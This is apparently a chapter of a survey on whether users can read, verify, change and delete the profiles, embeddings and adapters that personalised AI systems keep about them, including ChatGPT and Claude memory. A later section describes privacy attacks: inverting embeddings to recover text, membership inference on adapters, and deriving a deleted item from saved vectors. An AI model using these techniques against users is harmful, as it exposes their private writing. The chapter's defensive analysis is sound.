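Reading, verifying, changing and deleting information about a user are separate abilities, and a format that offers one may not offer the others. Suppose the film reviewer's text profile lists her as disliking comedies. She can read that sentence, but to verify it she needs the reviews behind it, which might be two harsh reviews of bad comedies and ten kind reviews of other comedies. If she changes it to "likes dry comedies", she will expect the system to change how it treats dry comedies and nothing else. If she deletes it, she will expect it to stay deleted when the system next summarises her history.

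Proponents of editable profiles hope that text offers all four. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed that recommender systems summarise their users in ordinary language, so that people could update the summary and see new recommendations immediately. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) presented a working system that wrote profiles from people's reviews, partly in their own vocabulary. A person can read such a profile, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the profile determines what the system does.

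### Testing an edit

An edit test changes one statement in the profile, keeps the decoder and the new situations fixed, and compares the outputs before and after the change. Outputs for the items that the statement concerns should change in the right direction, and the others should stay roughly the same.

A change in the output is not enough. Any predicted rating can be split into three parts:

rating = a(profile) + b(item) + c(profile, item)

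A predicted rating is the sum of how generously this person rates in general, how good the item is in general, and how well the two fit (c). If c is always zero, editing the profile changes every rating by the same amount. Two films predicted at 4.2 and 3.9 stars might rise to 4.4 and 4.1, and the system would still recommend them in the same order.

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) found nearly this pattern when they rebuilt the 2024 system in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*. They predicted ratings of 330 films and programmes, 110 each from romance, action and crime, for someone who likes romantic comedies. They then swapped in the profile of someone whose favourite genre is crime and mystery thrillers. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 stars for crime, 0.066 for action and 0.059 for romance, and the differences between genres were not statistically significant. The number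 of crime titles in the top 50 rose from 14 to 15.

Across 25 real profiles and 24 items, the profile accounted for 48.5 per cent of the variation in predicted ratings, while the fit between profile and item accounted for 16.1 per cent. The model mostly used the profile to judge how generously the person rated items. This is almost the reverse of BLUE's profiles, which recorded tastes but lost the rating scale.

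Mamie and van den Bergh trace the problem to the training objective. The model learned to predict ratings of items that people had chosen and reviewed, so its training data never paired a person with an item she would have ignored. In a further test, it had to pick out an item the person had chosen from among 99 others. It placed that item at the 51st percentile on average, where chance is the 50th, while a standard recommender trained to rank items reached the 81st. The profiles predicted ratings almost as well as raw reviews did (a mean error of 0.784 stars against 0.763), so ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. The edit test used only three short profiles written by the researchers, so it could have missed a small effect on genre. Their conclusion still describes editing as a way to steer predictions, which their results don't support.

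### Edits that do steer

Systems built to rank items respond better. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one model describes each item in words, based on its picture, sound or trailer, and another summarises a person's items as a profile. A text encoder turns the profile into a vector, and training aligns that vector with the one a conventional recommender computes for the same person. The recommender's scoring component then ranks the catalogue.

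To test edits, Öncel and colleagues had a language model add or remove one concept in a profile, such as a film genre, and counted how many of the top 20 recommendations had that concept. Removing a genre lowered its share of the recommendations, and adding one raised it. Drama's share was harder to change, probably because half the catalogue carries that label and it overlaps with other genres. In ratings by two language models, more than 98 per cent of the edits to clothing profiles left the rest of the profile intact.

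Edits that introduced a dislike were less reliable. When Öncel and colleagues changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", horror films fell consistently only in the version of the system trained on profiles that contained dislikes. The other version was trained on profiles that mentioned a genre only if the person liked it, so training did little to teach the encoder how "dislikes" changes the meaning of the word after it.

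Control through text also reduces accuracy. With one of the seven recommenders tested, ranking quality (NDCG) fell by 6 per cent on films, 16 per cent on clothing and 28 per cent on music when the text profile replaced the usual vector. Öncel and colleagues call their results competitive, which is fair for films but overstates the results for music. To improve accuracy, their design also lets the system replace the text with a vector computed from a known user's history. If an operator did that but still displayed the profile, users would see a description that their recommendations were no longer based on.

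Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of requests in *SteerEval*, covering 19 genres and 75 content warnings such as "the dog dies". For each request, they added one sentence to a profile and had Llama-3.1-8B score 100 films, half of which matched the topic. They measured AUC, which is the share of pairs of one matching and one non-matching film in which the matching film ranks higher. An AUC of 0.5 means no preference.

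| How the system ranks films | "More of this" (change in AUC, higher is better) | "Less of this" (change in AUC, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Language model, after a rewrite of the whole profile | +0.059 | −0.038 |
| Language model told which films match | +0.130 | −0.168 |
| Similarity between embeddings | +0.064 | +0.047 |

With the language model as scorer, requests for more of something worked on 89 of the 94 topics and requests for less on 76, but the effects were small. A change of 0.027 reverses about 66 of the 2,500 pairs in a set of 100 films. A viewer who asked never to see a dog die would hardly notice a change of that size, and on that topic the change was only 0.001. The effect of asking for less grew sixfold when the film descriptions said whether the topic appeared, so much of the weakness came from missing knowledge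 about the films.

In the embedding system, adding a sentence about not wanting mysteries made the profile more similar to mysteries, because both texts then mentioned them. The same sentence can therefore have opposite effects in two products, and someone editing a profile can't see which kind of system will use it.

Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a rewrite removes older statements that conflict with the new one. Sorensen and colleagues also list conflicting statements as an open question for their value profiles. Their decoder clearly responds to what a profile means. On the vaccine question described earlier, it gave 92 per cent probability to "moral" with the liberty profile and 94 per cent to "immoral" with the collective-good one. This may be because they trained only the decoder. Training the encoder as well could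 have led the two to use words in ways that don't match their ordinary meanings. But responding to two very different profiles is much easier than responding correctly to one changed sentence.

Researchers or language models made the edits in all of these tests, so the tests don't show how people would edit their own profiles or whether they would be happier with the results.

### Checking a profile against the record

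Generated profiles can contain invented traits, so a person needs a way to trace a statement to its source. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for ChatGPT's saved memories, which are short written statements about a user. Eighty people donated data they had requested from OpenAI under European data protection law. The files link each memory to the message that triggered it, so the researchers could compare the two.

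Of 2,050 memories, 84 per cent were judged to be directly grounded in what the user had said. That is a good result for short statements, most of which probably repeat a single remark. A statement such as "almost never gives five stars" is harder to check because no single review supports it, and the reviewer would have to go through all 200 reviews. Links to sources also can't show what a profile leaves out.

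It helps if the system stores observations and guesses separately. In an experiment in *The Personalization Mirage*, the stored memory had one field for what the model had directly observed and others for personality traits and predictions. But the model had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Few people contradict a guess they don't know about, so a wrong guess could stay in the memory indefinitely.

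### Retrieved items are easy to show

With retrieved history, the system can show the reviewer the four reviews it put in the prompt. She can recognise them as her own, so she only has to check that they were recorded correctly. If she removes one, the search program replaces it with the fifth-best match.

She can see the four retrieved reviews, but not how they affected the answer. The system could measure this by generating the answer again without each review in turn, but that takes four extra runs and the results apply only to that request. Next week's request will retrieve different reviews. The system also stores no general statement, such as "she dislikes padding", that she could confirm or deny. Reading all 200 reviews would show her what the system has stored, but not what it infers about her from them.

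Retrieved history is also awkward to correct, because a record of what a user wrote should stay accurate. If her taste has changed, the natural remedy is to add an entry saying so, but the search program then has to find the new entry whenever it finds the old ones. The same problem arises when a user asks the assistant to forget a preference and the system stores the request as a new entry without deleting the old one. Hayashi and Shin's retriever did badly on these requests.

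### Can anyone read a vector?

Printing the numbers in her embedding would not help the reviewer, because single numbers in a vector often have no fixed meaning. If a system scores a film by the dot product of the user's vector u and the film's vector v, then for any rotation R

(Ru) · (Rv) = u · v

Applying the same rotation to every vector in the system changes nearly all the numbers but leaves the recommendations the same. An operator could still move the reviewer's vector along one dimension and see how her recommendations change, but this may alter how the system represents her taste for documentaries, her preferred film length and several other things at once.

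Nearest neighbours are more informative. The system lists the films or people closest to her vector. A list of long, quiet documentaries would give her a rough idea of how the system places her, but not why those films are close. If the neighbours are people, the list also discloses something about them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a vector, using people for whom that property is already known. Mamie and van den Bergh trained one on the vectors that their recommender computed internally from 1,500 users' profiles. It correctly predicted the main genre in each person's real review history 44.9 per cent of the time, while always answering "romance" would have been right 53.0 per cent of the time. The vectors formed clear clusters in a plot, but these matched the wording of the profiles and had almost no relation to what people had watched.

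Another probe distinguished romance profiles from crime profiles. The researchers changed the vectors inside the model until the probe's estimate for crime rose from 6 per cent to 100 per cent. The predicted ratings of crime titles barely moved, from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average rank changed by at most 0.2 places out of 330. Mamie and van den Bergh point out that the reversal was partly guaranteed, since they had added the direction that the probe reads. This makes the result a useful warning, because if the reviewer had seen the probe's reading on a settings page, she would have thought her correction had worked.

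Highlighting the words that most influenced a prediction was no more reliable. Genre words scored about half as high as other words in the profiles, and "widescreen" scored highest. Eleven of the 20 highest-scoring words were also in the top 20 for a model with random weights.

A more ambitious approach trains a language model to describe a user's vector in words. The model receives the vector in place of a word vector and learns to write a description that matches what is known about the user. The description reads well, which can make its errors harder to notice. For example, if people who like slow documentaries usually dislike musicals, the model may add a dislike of musicals that the user's vector doesn't contain.

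One way to check such a description is to encode it again and measure how close the new vector is to the original. Another is to give it to a decoder and see whether the decoder predicts what the vector-based system does. A description of a different user should do clearly worse on both checks. These checks work on averages, so a description could pass them with one invented sentence in it. The probe results also suggest a stricter test, in which someone edits the vector and sees whether the description and the recommendations change in the same direction. Until a system has passed that test, its descriptions are best treated as guesses about the user model.

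Latent-variable reward models have the same problem in a milder form. If a person is represented as weights on shared reward functions, and one of those functions measures restraint, the reviewer can read her weight on restraint as a number. Someone first has to check that the function is labeled correctly, using pairs of drafts that differ only in restraint. VPL's z has no such labels, but the encoder computes it from a handful of choices, so the reviewer can look at those choices, change one she regrets and have z recomputed. Kim and Kim's swapped choices in effect test whether such edits work, and a collapsed VPL fails that test.

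### Questioning an adapter

An adapter has millions of numbers and no list of neighbours that means much to a reader. Its advantage is that the shared model stays frozen, so an operator can switch the adapter off and compare. For a request x and a response y, the adapter's effect is

log p(y | x, adapter on) − log p(y | x, adapter off)

One can test what an adapter has learned by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. To check for the reviewer's rule about padding, one could write two descriptions of the same slow film, one in which the camera waits for something and one in which the director is filling time. If the adapter raises the probability of four stars from 0.3 to 0.6 for the first description and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 for the second, it has learned something like her rule. If it raises both probabilities, it has learned only that she likes slow films. However,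 this method finds only what somebody thought to test for.

Asking the adapted model to describe the reviewer is quicker but less trustworthy, because the model was trained to write like her, not to describe her writing accurately.

Recent methods try to train a model to describe a weight change attached to it. They train it on many weight changes whose content is known, then attach an unfamiliar one and ask for a description. Success with planted content is encouraging, but a planted fact or habit is distinct and has a known right answer. A personal adapter holds many faint tendencies, and much of it may be common to all users, as the similarities between OPPU's adapters suggest. The description might therefore fit film reviewers in general rather than the particular user. A simple control would be to describe several people's adapters and ask each person to pick out the description of their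 own.

An adapter can be unreadable even when it has few numbers per person. LINEUP trains only eight, but each one sets the strength of an unnamed component.

### What deletion requires

Deletion is simplest for retrieved history. Once the system deletes an item, along with its search index entry and any cached copies, later answers cannot draw on it.

Deleting a sentence from a text profile is just as easy, but the sentence may return. If the two harsh comedy reviews are still in the history, the system may again conclude that the reviewer dislikes comedies when it next summarizes that history. The deletion will last only if the reviews are removed too, or if a note stops the system from drawing the same conclusion.

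Some vectors allow exact deletion. A steering vector such as StyleVector is a plain average of one vector dᵢ for each past text. If s is the average over n texts, the average without text i is

s′ = (n·s − dᵢ) / (n − 1)

This takes no retraining, provided that the system can still compute dᵢ. However, anyone who has the vectors from before and after the deletion can rearrange the formula to get dᵢ = n·s − (n − 1)·s′, which is the contribution of the text that the person wanted removed. Deletion therefore has to include old copies of the vector.

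Each step in training an adapter or a prefix starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so one review influences every later step and can't be subtracted afterwards. The dependable way to remove its influence is to train again without that review. This takes little compute for one person, but the operator must have kept the rest of the person's history.

A person's data is harder to remove from shared components. TAP-PER's encoder, VPL's reward network and OPPU's task-trained base model are all trained on data from many people. Deleting the reviewer's own prefix, z or adapter leaves in place whatever those components learned from her data. Per-Pcs builds other users' adapters from pieces of the 50 sharers' adapters. If a sharer withdrew, the operator would have to find and reassemble every adapter that included her pieces.

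### What each format can leak

Any method that helps the reviewer read her user model would also help someone else read it. Even if she can't interpret a format, an attacker with better tools and more patience may be able to.

Text exposes personal information most directly. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28 per cent of the ChatGPT memories, and information about the user's mental states, such as a fear of failure, in 52 per cent. Health information appeared in the memories of 35 per cent of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless asked. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74 per cent of the time. A profile can also reveal things the person never said. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want their underlying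 values exposed, and suggest letting them write their own profiles or assigning them to one of a few shared ones, which would reveal much less.

With retrieved history, the original words enter the prompt at every request, so whoever runs the language model receives them, and they can appear in an answer that someone else sees.

The risk with embeddings is that an attacker could reconstruct the text behind them. An attacker who has the same encoder can guess a text, encode it, compare the result with the stolen vector and keep improving the guess, or train a network to recover the text in one step. One short review should be much easier to reconstruct from its vector than 200 reviews from their average. Persona-Plug and TAP-PER keep a vector for every past item, so an operator who deletes the reviews but keeps these vectors may not have removed what the reviews said. An attacker who has TAP-PER's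 language model could compare the stored vectors with the model's vocabulary and perhaps recover many of the words, which may reveal enough even without their order.

The standard attack on adapters is membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker compares the text's probability with the adapter on and off. If the adapter adds 0.1 per token to the log-probability of unseen reviews in the reviewer's style but 0.6 to that of an anonymous article, the article was probably in the training data and the reviewer probably wrote it. Training for many passes over a short history should make the attack easier, because the model then fits each text more closely.

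PRISP uses neither other people's adapters nor training examples from other users, which removes two routes by which one person's data could reach another. Park and colleagues therefore describe it as free of privacy issues by design, but their comparison records only which data each method uses, not how much someone could learn about a user from an adapter. They also write that adapted parameters may encode sensitive information, which applies to PRISP's own adapters. Keeping the adapter on the reviewer's phone protects her from the company only if the language model runs there too, and it doesn't protect her from someone who copies the phone's files.

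### What ChatGPT and Claude show their users

The memory features of large assistants mostly use text and past conversations, so people can read at least part of what is stored. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT's controls in 2026 may include a memory summary, a list of saved memories and switches for using saved memories and past chats, depending on the account. A guide by AI Toolbox (2026), which its publisher checked against OpenAI's help pages in late September, adds that users can correct the summary, mark topics not to be mentioned again and see sources under a personalised reply. The sources allow some verification, which a list of memories alone does not.

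The same guide reports that, according to OpenAI, the summary may not include everything Memory can draw on. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT determines which of the available information is relevant to a response. Even if the summary is accurate, an answer can therefore be influenced by information that isn't in it.

Deleting a ChatGPT chat doesn't remove a memory saved from it, and OpenAI tells users to delete saved memories separately. Turning Memory off leaves past chats in place, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them, as happened with the returning sentence in the comedy example. OpenAI says it may also train its models on chats and saved memories if the user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. Deleting a memory would not by itself undo that training.

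Claude's memory was originally a single summary, which Anthropic said users could view and edit, plus a separate memory for each project. Anthropic has since moved users to a newer version. Its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains how to review and edit what Claude has saved, and gives 9 September 2026 as the deadline for exporting memories from the old version. Memory is on by default for individual plans, and account owners decide whether to use it on team and enterprise plans.

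Users can also import memories from elsewhere, which Claude stores as separate entries for them to review. But Anthropic warns that Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may not keep unrelated personal details. An accurate statement that a user imports may therefore have no effect unless she enters it again by hand as an edit.

Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly asked for only 4 per cent of ChatGPT's saved memories, with phrases such as "remember that". They searched for set phrases and may have missed indirect requests, but the true figure is unlikely to be high. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to know which memory a new one had replaced, to edit single entries and to set memories to expire. One objected to the model's summarising and thought that users should do the editing. *When Are LLM Inferences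 Acceptable?* (2026) cites older studies of advertising profiles in which people were often surprised by what companies had inferred about them, and changed their profiles when given the chance to see them.

The table compares the formats on the four abilities and on leakage.

| Format | Read | Verify | Change with the expected effect | Delete | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text profile | Yes | Possible if statements link to sources; omissions stay hidden | Works in some ranking systems, often weakly; dislikes can backfire | Easy, but the statement can return from the history | Plain statements, including inferred traits |
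| Retrieved history | Each item, but no overall picture | Yes, since the items are the record | Remove or add items; the effect varies by request | Easy and complete, if indexes and copies go too | The person's own words |
| User embedding | Only through neighbours, probes or generated descriptions | Weak; a probe's reading can change while the output doesn't | No dependable method | Exact for plain averages; otherwise retrain | Reconstruction of past texts |
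| Per-user adapter | Only through its behaviour or generated descriptions | By comparing outputs with the adapter on and off | Change the examples and retrain | Retrain without the item | Signs of which texts it trained on |
| Latent-variable reward model | Weights on labelled functions, yes; VPL's z, no | Check against the person's choices | Change a choice and recompute, if the model hasn't collapsed | Remove a choice and recompute; shared parts keep what they learned | Preferences inferred from choices |
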